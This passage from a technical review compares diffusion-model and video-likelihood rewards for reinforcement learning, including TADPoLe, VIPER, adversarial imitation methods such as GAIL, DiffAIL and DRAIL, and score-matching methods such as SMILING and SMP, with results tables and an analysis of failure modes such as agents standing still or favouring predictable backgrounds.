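Most poses have no true reward, so Luo and colleagues paid 25 people to judge one video from each trained agent. For "a person kneeling", 64% said that TADPoLe's agent fitted the prompt, compared with 48% for the agent trained with the CLIP reward. The figures were 60% and 52% for the lotus position, and 84% and 16% for a standing dog. For the splits, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on robot videos scored slightly higher than TADPoLe (88% against 84%).

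The viewers also chose the more natural of two videos, one from TADPoLe and one from a CLIP reward. In each of the six comparisons, between 62.5% and 87.5% of them chose TADPoLe. With so few viewers, 62.5% could be chance. Each agent also had only one video, which shows the result of one training run rather than the method's usual performance. The study didn't compare agents trained with and without the reconstruction term, so the results don't show that this term caused the natural movement.

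### Robot-arm tasks and the sparse signal

On Meta-World, Luo and colleagues added the text reward to twice the sparse success signal. In their main comparison, across ten tasks, the success rate was 50.6% with TADPoLe and 25.0% with the CLIP reward. The appendix also gives results for the sparse signal alone.

| Task (success rate, %) | Sparse signal alone | With CLIP reward | With TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|---|
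| Door open | 0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Door close | 99.7 | 79.7 | 100 |
| Drawer open | 74.7 | 10.0 | 45.3 |
| Drawer close | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Window open | 94.3 | 9.7 | 74.0 |
| Window close | 93.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Coffee push | 46.3 | 4.0 | 18.6 |
| Button press | 86.7 | 30.0 | 73.0 |
| Soccer | 12.7 | 5.3 | 25.0 |
| Lever pull | 0 | 11.3 | 0 |
| Average | 60.7 | 25.0 | 50.6 |

The sparse signal alone had an average success rate of 50.6% across all 12 tasks, compared with 42.2% for TADPoLe and 20.8% for the CLIP reward. These averages include two tasks that no method solved. Adding TADPoLe lowered the success rate on five tasks and clearly raised it on two.

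Luo and colleagues conclude that TADPoLe is the better of the two text rewards and emphasize that it can open the door, which neither alternative did. The door result has a standard deviation of 49 points over ten runs, which would result if four runs always succeeded and six always failed. The result for closing the window fits the same pattern, with three successful runs out of ten.

One possible reason for the drop on other tasks is that the agent receives the text reward at every step, whether or not it has finished the task. An arm hovering next to a half-closed window may look enough like "closing a window" to earn the reward. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, by another group, also reports that TADPoLe did worse than the other baselines on five harder Meta-World tasks.

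### Scaling, weights and nouns

Luo and colleagues tested symlog against other ways of scaling the two terms, with three runs each. For standing, the choice hardly mattered, with all returns between 237 and 267. For walking, the humanoid's return was 226 with symlog, 135 with standardized rewards, 61 with rewards rescaled to a fixed range and 5 with no scaling beyond the weights. The 226 is far above the walking return of 146 in the main results, which are averages over five runs, so only large differences between settings in these small tests are worth relying on.

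They also varied the weights of the two terms:

| Alignment weight | Reconstruction weight | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2000 | 250 | 3 |
| 1000 | 2000 | 240 | 121 |
| 2000 | 2000 | 218 | 90 |
| 2000 | 1000 | 196 | 152 |
| 2000 | 200 | 262 | 226 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the alignment term is crucial. The walking results support this, since the agent failed completely when the alignment weight was lowest. But no setting removes either term, so the table can't show whether the reconstruction term is needed. The best results came with the smallest reconstruction weight, so that term, the one with the clear probabilistic meaning, may contribute little to the reward that works best.

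The wording of the prompt matters as well. Changing "a person standing" to "a person standing with hands on hips" or "with hands above head" produced visibly different poses. However, it is hard to control how much each word counts, and Luo and colleagues warn that an agent may stay still because the reward responds mainly to the noun. The log-likelihood ratio suggests why. For "a dog walking", it splits into two parts:

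[ln p(image | "a dog") − ln p(image)] + [ln p(image | "a dog walking") − ln p(image | "a dog")]

Every frame shows the dog, so the first bracket is large whatever the dog does, and only the second bracket rewards walking. Using the prediction for "a dog" as the baseline, instead of the prediction without a prompt, would isolate the second bracket. Kong and colleagues define such a conditional measure for analysing images, but the TADPoLe experiments always use the empty prompt as the baseline.

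Luo and colleagues also note that training twice with the same prompt can lead to different behaviours, because the program draws new noise for every frame.

### Adapting the video model to the simulator

AnimateDiff learned from internet videos, which look little like a simulator. Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, kept Video-TADPoLe's reward and compared several ways of adapting the model behind it:

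- Direct fine-tuning continues training AnimateDiff's motion component on videos from the simulator.
- Subject customization uses about 20 still images to teach the model what the robot or figure looks like, and leaves the motion component alone.
- Probabilistic adaptation trains a small video model on the simulator's videos and combines its noise predictions with AnimateDiff's. In the inverse version, AnimateDiff has the leading role and the small model adjusts its prediction.

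Subject customization worked best for walking, raising the humanoid's return from 146 to 175 and the dog's from 60 to 118. The improvement for the humanoid is uncertain because the spread between the five runs was large (about 43 for the humanoid and 50 for the dog). Still images helped even though the task is about movement, apparently because the model could already represent walking well enough but not the figure's appearance. For a new prompt, "a dog jumping", direct fine-tuning gave the best behaviour, judged by eye.

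On nine Meta-World tasks, seven of which were missing from the adaptation videos, the inverse version succeeded 68.3% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the unadapted model and 44.0% for subject customization. These averages come from only three runs per task. In the 2024 experiments, the sparse success signal alone averaged about 67% on the same nine tasks, so the best adapted reward doesn't clearly beat it overall. The adapted reward does do better on door opening, at 65.6% against 0%. Adaptation also partly restores the need for demonstrations that TADPoLe had removed, since the small model trained on 25 expert videos for each of seven tasks.

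The improvements in 2025 came from adapting AnimateDiff, a 2023 model, rather than from using a newer one. Text-to-video models have improved a great deal since 2023, but better video generation may not be enough to produce a good reward. Direct fine-tuning made the generated videos of unseen tasks statistically much closer to real ones, yet agents trained on the fine-tuned model's reward succeeded only 31.0% of the time.

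## Diffusion models as discriminators and density estimators

The denoising error can also be used to compare an agent with a demonstrator, without a text prompt. Several methods train a diffusion model on recordings of a skilled performer and reward the agent when the model denoises its behaviour with low error. Most of these methods try to fix problems with adversarial imitation, where a classifier supplies the reward, though some keep the classifier in a new form. Nearly all use joint angles and velocities instead of video.

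### A classifier that supplies the reward

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two networks in alternation. The discriminator D receives a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its training maximizes

average over the demonstrator's data of ln D + average over the agent's data of ln(1 − D)

which pushes the output towards 1 for the demonstrator and towards 0 for the agent. The policy then learns from a reward based on D, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour, and so on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, give the best possible discriminator for a fixed policy:

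D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_agent)

Here p_expert and p_agent measure how often the demonstrator and the agent produce a given state and action. Therefore ln D − ln(1 − D) equals ln p_expert − ln p_agent. The table shows the three usual rewards for the figure that crosses a room.

| | Demonstrations | Agent | D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks | 50% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.49 | −0.96 | −0.47 |
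| Hops | 30% | 15% | 0.67 | 1.10 | −0.41 | 0.69 |
| Crawls | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.39 |

All three rewards favour what the agent does too rarely, and the one in the last column is the same as FORM's. GAIL estimates the ratio with one classifier, whereas FORM estimates each probability with a separate model.

As with the log-likelihood reward, the sign of the discriminator reward matters when an episode can end early. *Parallelized and Randomized Adversarial Imitation Learning for Safety-Critical Self-Driving Vehicles* (2021) describes −ln(1 − D), which is always positive, as a survival bonus, and ln D, which is always negative, as a penalty for every step.

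GAIfO gives the discriminator two successive states instead of a state and an action, so it can learn from recordings without actions. *RAIL* (2021) treats GAIL and GAIfO as one family, whose members differ in the reinforcement learning algorithm and the discriminator's inputs. *AMP* (2021) uses a discriminator like GAIfO's to make a simulated character move naturally while it performs a task such as walking to a target. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of the discriminator's reward and a task reward, usually equally weighted.

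### Why adversarial training is unstable

*Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lai, Wang et al., 2024) calls GAIL's training "often brittle and unstable", partly because the discriminator, D, can become too good. Early in training, the agent's behaviour looks nothing like the demonstrations, so D soon falls close to 0 for everything the agent does. If one attempt gets 0.001 and a better one 0.002, the rewards −ln(1 − D) are also about 0.001 and 0.002, which gives the agent almost nothing to learn from.

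Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) add in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* that the reward shifts as the discriminator trains and is also uneven, so a small improvement in behaviour may not raise it. In their example, an AMP agent learned to walk in a given style, but its performance fluctuated throughout training and had dropped again after 16 million samples.

The discriminator can also separate the two sets of data by features irrelevant to the task, as the experiments with GAIfO showed. Jaegle and colleagues attribute this to GAIL comparing how often each state occurs over whole episodes. A robot's workplace will differ from the laboratory where the demonstrations were recorded, for example in surface texture, and no number of demonstrations covers every such difference.

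Training a discriminator once and then freezing it gives a fixed reward, but new policies can exploit it. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this with AMP by training a policy and a discriminator together, then freezing the discriminator and using it to train a new policy on the same task. Across twelve styles of walking, a separate classifier recognized the intended style 96% of the time with ordinary AMP and 21% with the frozen discriminator. The new policies had found unnatural movements that the discriminator scored highly. The discriminator had learned only to distinguish the demonstrations from the movements of the policy it was trained with, so it was unreliable for anything else.

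### DiffAIL: the error as a probability

DiffAIL keeps GAIL's game but uses a diffusion model as the discriminator. From the model's denoising error for a state and action, the program computes

D = exp(−denoising error)

An error of 0.1 gives D ≈ 0.90 and an error of 2 gives D ≈ 0.14. The reward is −ln(1 − D) averaged over the ten noise levels, so errors of 0.1 and 2 give rewards of 2.35 and 0.15.

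When this D is used in GAIL's objective, the term for the demonstrations, ln D, is minus the denoising error, so the model trains on them like any other diffusion model. The term for the agent's data, ln(1 − D), trains it to denoise that data badly. If the agent copied the demonstrations perfectly, the best D would be 0.5 everywhere, which means a denoising error of 0.69 even on the demonstrations. In theory, then, successful training ends with a model that denoises the demonstrations poorly. Wang and colleagues note that training stops before that point in practice.

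The DiffAIL experiments used four bodies in the MuJoCo simulator and a single demonstration of 1,000 steps. CFIL, the strongest baseline on average, estimates the log ratio with normalizing flows, networks that compute exact densities.

| Return | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3,402 | 4,463 | 4,228 | 6,717 |
| GAIL | 2,916 | 4,383 | 4,530 | 1,943 |
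| CFIL | 3,235 | 4,977 | 4,222 | 5,040 |
| DiffAIL | 3,382 | 5,362 | 5,143 | 6,292 |

These are the best returns during training, averaged over five runs, so they don't show any later collapse. DiffAIL beat the demonstrator by about 20% on HalfCheetah and Ant. Exact imitation would only match the demonstrator, so the extra return must come from picking the best moment in training or from a reward that favours something other than copying. These results used the recorded actions. In a second experiment, the model received pairs of successive states instead, and DiffAIL again reached the demonstrator's level from one demonstration without retuning.

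Wang and colleagues also tested the discriminator on 36 unseen demonstrations. DiffAIL's discriminator output at least 0.5 on 93% to 99% of the steps, compared with 82% to 91% for GAIL's. A discriminator that always output 1 would get a perfect score on this test, so the correlation between the discriminator's return and the true return is better evidence. It was at least 97% in all four environments for DiffAIL, while for GAIL it was 54% in one environment and −89% in another, where the reward went down as the agent got better.

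DiffAIL still trains the policy against a discriminator, and some of the instability of adversarial training remains. It needed a gradient penalty, and some Walker2d runs collapsed when it used only two noise levels.

### DRAIL: the difference between two errors

DRAIL (Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning), the method of Lai and colleagues, gives the diffusion model a label as an extra input, either "expert" or "agent". The program measures the denoising error of the same data under each label. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) writes the discriminator as

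D = σ(error with "agent" − error with "expert")

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), the logarithms cancel and leave

reward = error with "agent" − error with "expert"

This has the same form as the log-likelihood ratio behind TADPoLe's reconstruction term, with the two labels replacing the prompt and the empty prompt. The subtraction again removes whatever makes the data hard to denoise in general, as the table illustrates with invented numbers.

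| Movement | Error, "expert" | Error, "agent" | DRAIL's reward | exp(−error, "expert") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, typical of the demonstrator | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| Complicated, typical of the demonstrator | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Simple, typical of the agent | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.74 |

The last column applies DiffAIL's formula to the "expert" error. The resulting values rank the agent's simple movement above the demonstrator's complicated one. DiffAIL can correct this ranking only by training further until the error on the agent's movement has risen far enough.

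According to *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, DRAIL gives a more robust reward and overfits the demonstrations less than an ordinary discriminator does. The paper adapts DRAIL to pairs of states, so that it no longer needs actions, and uses −ln(1 − D) as the reward.

*Stack more levels* (2026) uses the difference form to make game-playing agents more human-like. It starts from Mario agents that already play competently in three styles, such as collecting coins, and fine-tunes each on 50 recordings of people playing in that style. The fine-tuning reward is the agent's original reward plus DRAIL's reward multiplied by a weight between 1.2 and 2.9. The diffusion model only has to correct the style, since the agents have already learned to play from the game's own reward.

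*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a related method, DIFO, whose diffusion model predicts the next state from the current one and also serves as the classifier. Of these methods, DIFO is the closest to a video model that predicts the next frame. On a maze and a walking task, averaging the error over several noise levels performed about the same as using one, so DIFO uses one.

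### SMILING: refitting only the agent's model

An alternative to training a classifier is to estimate the distribution of the demonstrator's data and use that estimate as the reward. *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (2020) is an early example that learns the density itself. A density is hard to estimate because it must add up to 1 over all possible states. The slope of the log-density, called the score, is easier to estimate because a diffusion model learns it through ordinary regression, by predicting noise.

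SMILING (Score-Matching Imitation Learning), from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, works as follows:

1. A diffusion model learns to denoise the demonstrator's states and then stays fixed.
2. A second diffusion model learns to denoise the states that all the agent's policies so far have visited.
3. The cost of a state is the first model's denoising error minus the second's, averaged over noise levels and noise draws.
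4. A reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy with a low cost, and the loop returns to step 2.

Subtracting the error of the agent's model serves the same purpose as the agent's model in FORM. If both models have an error of 0.5 in some region, the cost there is 0. If the demonstrator's model has an error of 0.6 and the agent's has 0.2, the cost is 0.4, because the agent goes there much more than the demonstrator did. The demonstrator's model alone would give the two regions nearly the same cost (0.5 and 0.6).

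Wu and colleagues present the objective as a new divergence, the squared gap between the two scores averaged over all noise levels. For the noising process they analyse, this average is almost exactly proportional to the reverse KL divergence between the agent's states and the demonstrator's, because the KL divergence shrinks during noising at the rate given by the squared gap. SMILING therefore has much the same objective as FORM, but for single states instead of transitions.

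SMILING still has an adversarial element, since Wu and colleagues write its objective as a zero-sum game between the policy and the second diffusion model. Unlike in GAIL, the second player only has to solve a regression, and it trains on data from all earlier policies, which keeps it from fitting only the latest one. They also prove that if either the demonstrator or the agent performs consistently, the bound on the performance gap between them is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrated states. Earlier bounds shrank with the square root of that number, so ten times the data cut them only about threefold.

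Wu and colleagues recorded five episodes per task, or 5,000 states, without actions. The six tasks included a running cheetah and a humanoid that walks, sits, crawls or moves between poles. SMILING reached the demonstrator's level and beat all baselines on five of them. No method reached that level on sitting. The main baseline was DAC, a version of GAIL that learns from stored experience and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as SMILING. On the cheetah, DAC learned faster at first but oscillated strongly after two million steps. DiffAIL collapsed at the start of training on all four humanoid tasks, with its network weights growing to infinity. This tempers DiffAIL's results on simpler bodies, though the collapse may be due as much to the settings used in the rerun as to the method.

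### NEAR and SMP: rewards learned before the agent starts

Neither NEAR nor SMP learns a model of the agent, so the demonstrations are needed only before reinforcement learning begins.

NEAR learns an energy function, a network that outputs one number measuring how close a pair of successive states is to the demonstrations. It trains the network on demonstrations with added noise, so that the slope of the energy points from a noisy sample back to the original. Adding more noise makes the energy reliable for agents farther from the demonstrations, but also less precise.

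The reward therefore starts at the blurriest level. When the agent's average energy has improved by more than a threshold, the program switches to the next sharper level, and it switches back if the average drops too far. The reward for a given movement changes at each switch, but the network learned all the reward functions in advance. Diwan and colleagues report results comparable to AMP's on several measures for humanoid walking, running and martial arts.

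SMP (Score-Matching Motion Priors) trains a diffusion model on ten-frame clips of motion data. After each step, the program adds noise to the agent's last ten frames and computes

reward = exp(−w × average denoising error)

where w is a fixed weight. The average covers three fixed noise levels out of 50 (levels 8, 15 and 22), after dividing each error by its running mean. That division means that the reward isn't perfectly constant, since the same motion can score slightly differently as the mean moves.

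Mu and colleagues derive this reward from score distillation. But reinforcement learning uses only the size of the error, so the agent minimizes the denoising error itself, an objective that produced unrealistic images when Poole and colleagues tried it. It worked for motion, and the ablations suggest that the choice of noise levels was a large part of the reason. With one random level per reward, agents that should have learned a backflip often stood still or fell backwards, and their average position error was 19.5 cm, compared with 6.9 cm for the fixed set of three levels. Scoring the same clip 1,024 times gave a variance of 1.14 with random levels and about 0.00001 with the fixed set. Averaging over three random levels would only cut the variance to a third, so nearly all of the reduction comes from fixing the levels.

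When the agent imitated six clips without any task reward, the average position error was 4.6 cm for both SMP and AMP, 9.2 cm for SMILING and 24.6 cm for the frozen AMP discriminator. SMILING may have been at a disadvantage, because Mu and colleagues describe it as scoring at one random noise level, whereas Wu and colleagues averaged over 500 samples.

The next table shows the normalized task return when the agent also received a task reward. The first three tasks use recordings of running, and the last uses only three seconds of walking, jogging and running.

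| Task | Task reward only | AMP | AMP, frozen | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Reaching a location | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Dodgeball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Matching a speed | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

The dodgeball agent learned to avoid a fast ball by jumping aside, a movement that isn't in the recordings of running. In steering and speed matching, the task reward alone did almost as well as SMP, so SMP's benefit there is natural-looking movement.

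A single SMP model trained on 20 hours of motion in 100 styles can also supply a separate reward for each style through classifier-free guidance. On average, it was as accurate as AMP, which needed a new discriminator for every style. Their accuracy differed on some individual styles, such as skipping, where SMP reached 65% and AMP 99%.

SMP has no counterpart to the agent's entropy, so the argument about the most probable video applies to it. Mu and colleagues do report that agents settle on a few skills, especially with large datasets. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) keeps the model frozen and adds a small trainable part that takes the context as input and learns from the reference motions most relevant to that context.

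### A reward from two frozen models

*Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) trains a reward network so that its gradient matches the difference between the outputs of two diffusion models, one of expert behaviour and one of ordinary behaviour. Each output is proportional to a score, the gradient of a log density, so the learned reward approximates the log ratio of the expert density to the ordinary one. The match is generally only approximate, because the difference between two learned outputs need not be the gradient of any function.

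Keeping the two models fixed is convenient but changes what the agent learns. If they matched the agent's and the demonstrators' proportions of walking, hopping and crawling in the table above, crawling would always earn 1.39, and the best policy would be to crawl every time. Under FORM and SMILING, that reward falls as the agent crawls more. Two fixed models reward whatever distinguishes experts from everyone else, and the agent can exaggerate it.

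### Cost and data

The methods differ most in how much they have to relearn and in how often they run a network to compute one reward.

| Method | Relearned as the policy changes | Network passes per reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAIL | The diffusion model | 10 | 1 episode of 1,000 steps |
| DRAIL | The diffusion model | 2 | 50 recordings per style (Mario) |
| SMILING | The agent's model | 1,000 | 5 episodes of 1,000 steps |
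| NEAR | Nothing | 1 | Clips of walking, running and martial arts |
| SMP | Only the running means | 3 | 3 seconds to 20 hours of motion |

SMILING's count is practical because its networks have one hidden layer of 256 units. SMP's model has about three million parameters and took up to five hours to train on one GPU. Training a policy with SMP to reach locations while lifting the knees high took 11.5 hours, compared with 6.2 hours with AMP, which used a smaller discriminator. But the diffusion model can be reused for other tasks, and because it can also generate the agent's starting poses, Mu and colleagues could discard the motion data.

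### What would change with pixels

The inputs to these methods leave out most of what a camera records. SMP's model, for example, receives the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation of each joint and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body, so the lighting, the camera angle and the wall behind the character can't affect the reward. With image inputs, they could. A denoising error averaged over a whole frame would depend largely on the background, as VIPER's sum over tokens does, and a discriminator could use any difference in the background to identify the agent. AMP was using image inputs when it did poorly against VIPER.

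Working from pixels would also take more compute. Two passes through a video model might be acceptable for every step of training, but SMILING's thousand would not be. SMILING and FORM would also each need a second video model that keeps learning, and DiffAIL and DRAIL would have the same problem with their discriminators. Three seconds of footage, which was enough for SMP, contains fewer than a hundred frames at ordinary frame rates, which is very little data for learning how images change. A model already trained on other video could supply that knowledge.

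SMP would be the easiest of these methods to move to video, because its model is frozen and needs only a few passes. Video-TADPoLe already has a similar design but uses a text prompt instead of motion data. Mu and colleagues say that such text-guided rewards often produce unnatural motion, and suggest that earlier attempts fell short partly because the rewards were noisy. Using fixed noise levels instead of TADPoLe's random ones would be an easy experiment.

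## When the likely behaviour is not the successful one

A likelihood reward is useful only if the agent's successes score higher than its failures. They usually do, because the demonstration videos show successes. Escontrela and colleagues found a positive correlation between VIPER's returns and the true returns over 40 trajectories. But in the same experiments, some agents earned a high likelihood by standing still, and another played erratically after a digit on the screen changed. Several of these errors occur because a likelihood measures how probable behaviour is rather than whether it succeeds, so a more accurate video model would remove only some of them.

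### Agents that stand still

Before Escontrela and colleagues lowered the frame rate of their RLBench videos, the video model gave high likelihoods to trajectories in which nothing moved, and the policies trained on it rarely moved or touched anything. The researchers suggest this happened partly because the simulated robot receives commands at a high frequency and the arms in the demonstrations accelerate slowly at first. Consecutive frames are therefore nearly identical, and a model can predict well by copying the last frame.

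The remedy was to keep only every fourth frame, so that the model predicts each frame from those 4, 8 and 12 steps earlier. To see why this can work, suppose a slow arm changes the tokens only once every ten steps, when it crosses into the next image patch. The model has to predict from three past frames whether the next one will be different.

| | Every frame | Every fourth frame |
|---|---|---|
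| Steps from the first past frame to the last | 2 | 8 |
| Probability of no change after three identical frames | 0.875 | 0 |
| Reward per step for a frozen arm | −0.13 | −4.6 |
| Average reward per step for the slow arm | −0.30 | −0.28 |

At the full frame rate, the frozen arm earns more than the arm that moves like the demonstrator's. When the model sees only every fourth frame, three identical frames mean that the arm has not crossed a patch for eight steps, so it must cross one during the next four. The model therefore gives staying still a probability of zero, though the −4.6 assumes that a real network would still give it 0.01.

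Frame skipping can't help when the demonstrator stays still, such as while the gripper closes or after the task is complete. The training videos contain frozen frames at those points, and the model correctly predicts more of them. A large skip also hides anything that happens between two sampled frames, such as an object slipping out of the gripper and back. The right skip depends on how fast the demonstrator moves, so someone has to work it out for each set of videos.

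If the video model received no past frames as context, the reward would depend on each frame separately. Escontrela and colleagues expect this would lead to stationary behaviour on many tasks, since the agent could find the most likely frame and hold it. Longer contexts improved performance on DeepMind Control, with diminishing returns. The BYOL agents often froze even though their model received past frames, perhaps because an unchanging pose is the easiest future to predict.

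Staying still is close to success when the task is to stand or balance, so the problem appears mainly when the agent has to go somewhere or move an object. Averaging results over many control tasks can hide it.

### Pixels that have nothing to do with the task

Because VIPER's reward weights every image token equally, the background can outweigh the task. For example, a frame might have 64 tokens, with two showing the object and 62 showing the background. The model usually gives each object token a probability of 0.9 and each background token 0.99.

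| Frame | Object tokens | Background tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, usual light | 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.83 |
| Failure, usual light | 0.3 | 0.99 | −3.03 |
| Success, slightly different shade | 0.9 | 0.95 | −3.39 |

Failing the task lowers the reward by 2.2 nats (the unit of a natural logarithm), and the change of shade lowers it by 2.6. The reward is therefore higher for a failure in the usual light than for a success in slightly different light, although each background token has barely changed.

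This matters more when the agent can influence the shade. If a cloud passes over the window whatever the agent does, every policy loses the same reward on average, and the change only adds noise. But if the arm casts a shadow on the table whenever it reaches for the object, the agent can avoid the loss by not reaching. The shadow could lower the reward by 2.6 nats in every frame, or about 51 nats over twenty frames, unless the model adapts to the new shade from the past frames.

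Escontrela and colleagues ran into this problem in the Atari game Pong. In the expert videos, the opponent's score was always zero. During training, the agent tended to behave more erratically as soon as the opponent scored. Covering the scoreboard when training the video model made the learned policies generally more stable.

The unmasked scoreboard penalizes the agent for conceding a point, but the new digit stays on the screen for the rest of the game. The model then has to predict every frame from a context unlike any in its training videos, so its probabilities for the ball and the paddles may become unreliable too. Escontrela and colleagues describe the resulting reward as noisier, so the agent gets its least reliable reward when it is behind and needs to recover.

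Masking works well for a scoreboard because it stays in one place and is easy to recognize as irrelevant. A shadow is harder to mask because it moves and may cover the object. Masking can also remove useful information, because the scoreboard is the clearest evidence in the picture of who is winning.

Standardization, the remedy that Huang and colleagues applied to VIPER, does not fix the problem in the table. Rescaling all the rewards in the same way keeps the three frames in the same order, so the failure still gets a higher reward than the success.

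An unpredictable background causes a loss that no amount of training can remove. Suppose that the robot carries its own camera, and that ten of its 64 tokens show a corridor with people walking past. If each of these tokens has two equally likely values, even a perfect model gives the actual value a probability of 0.5, and facing the corridor lowers the reward by about 6.8 nats per frame compared with facing a wall. This is three times the loss from failing the task. The agent would learn to work with its back to the corridor, or not to work at all if the object is on that side. The drawer with random contents, from the comparison with FORM, is another example of this preference for predictable states.

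### Simple images get the highest likelihoods

Research on still images has found that likelihood is a poor guide even to whether an image resembles the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one set of images and measured the likelihood it assigned to another. They reported the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a more likely image.

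| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A model trained on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to images of house numbers, which it had never seen, than to images of the kind it was trained on. The gap was about 3,300 bits per image, and each image has 3,072 values. Averaging five separately trained models did not change the result. It also appeared in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel much as VIPER's transformer predicts tokens. An image of a single colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

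Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the spread of pixel values. The two sets have similar average colours, but the house numbers vary less, so they lie near the centre of the range the model has learned. Making the images greyer, which reduces the spread further, raised their likelihood. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give the animals and vehicles a higher likelihood than the house numbers.

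In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) give a more general explanation: simple images get high likelihoods. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images in larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every stage. They also compressed images from a range of datasets and found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between file size and the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10. Compressed file size would therefore have done almost as well as the model at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

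Diffusion models have the same tendency. Normal sampling rarely shows this tendency because it produces typical images rather than the most likely ones. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that searches for images with very high likelihood. Depending on the noise level where the search started, it produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurred pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, each image from this sampler had a higher likelihood than all 512 ordinary samples it was compared with.

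In a separate test on photographs of faces, blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. The likelihood followed the size of the compressed file with a correlation of 97% over 1,344 images. The correlation is partly due to the test's design, since the images were all face photographs at seven strengths of blur, from none to extreme. Still, the result is consistent with the unrealistic pictures that Poole and colleagues got by minimizing the denoising error.

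These findings apply only partly to VIPER, which scores each frame given the previous ones. A detailed background that is already visible is easy to predict and lowers the reward little, while a sudden switch to a blank screen would be very surprising and lower it a lot. But a surprising change lowers the reward only once. Suppose that pushing a complicated object out of the camera's view lowers the reward by 5 nats, and that each later frame scores 0.3 nats higher without the object. After 17 frames, the agent has gained reward overall by removing the object it was supposed to pick up.

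#### Typical instead of most likely

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that familiar images should lie in the model's typical set, which need not be where the likelihood is highest. In the coin example, the log-likelihood of 1,000 heads in a row is about 26 standard deviations above the average for 1,000 tosses. The paper's test therefore compares the likelihoods of new inputs with the range found for the training data, and detected the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases.

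A reward could use the same idea by penalizing any distance from the experts' average likelihood, above or below. It would then penalize a permanently frozen scene, which the standardized reward still counts as better than the expert. However, many different scenes have the same likelihood, so a frozen arm beside a flickering lamp might match the expert's average. The test also works better on groups of inputs than on single ones, so the agent might get such a reward only at the end of an episode, which would make learning harder.

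### Subtracting a second model's likelihood

Another remedy is to subtract the log-likelihood under a second, more general model, as FORM and TADPoLe's reconstruction term do in different ways. In the 64-token example, suppose the second model has trained on all kinds of behaviour in the same scenes. It gives the object tokens a probability of 0.6 after both a success and a failure, and it responds to a change of shade just as the first model does.

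| Frame | First model alone | After subtracting the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Success, usual light | −0.83 | +0.81 |
| Failure, usual light | −3.03 | −1.39 |
| Success, slightly different shade | −3.39 | +0.81 |

The ranking is now correct, but it depends on the two models assigning similar probabilities to the background. If the second model assigns the changed background tokens a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.95, the last frame's score drops to −0.48, losing more than half of its lead over the failure. Serrà and colleagues object that an earlier method by Ren and colleagues, which subtracts the likelihood under a model of the background, also requires both models to capture the background equally well.

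Serrà and colleagues use a general-purpose image compressor instead of training a second model. The length of the compressed file acts as a negative log-likelihood, so their score measures how much better the trained model predicts the image than the compressor does. They evaluated the score using AUROC, which is how often it identifies the foreign image in a pair of one foreign and one familiar image. Guessing gives 0.5.

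| Foreign images, for models trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow: likelihood alone | Glow: with subtraction | PixelCNN++: likelihood alone | PixelCNN++: with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 (other animals and objects) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

Subtraction almost completely fixes the errors caused by simple images, but it helps much less with CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble those of CIFAR-10 in style and detail but show different things. With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the result on CIFAR-100 is close to chance. A robot's successes and failures are more like the CIFAR-100 case, because they take place in the same scene with the same objects and differ in a few patches. A compressor has no information about those patches, so a useful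 second model would have to be trained on footage of the same environment.

### Do video models prefer possible events?

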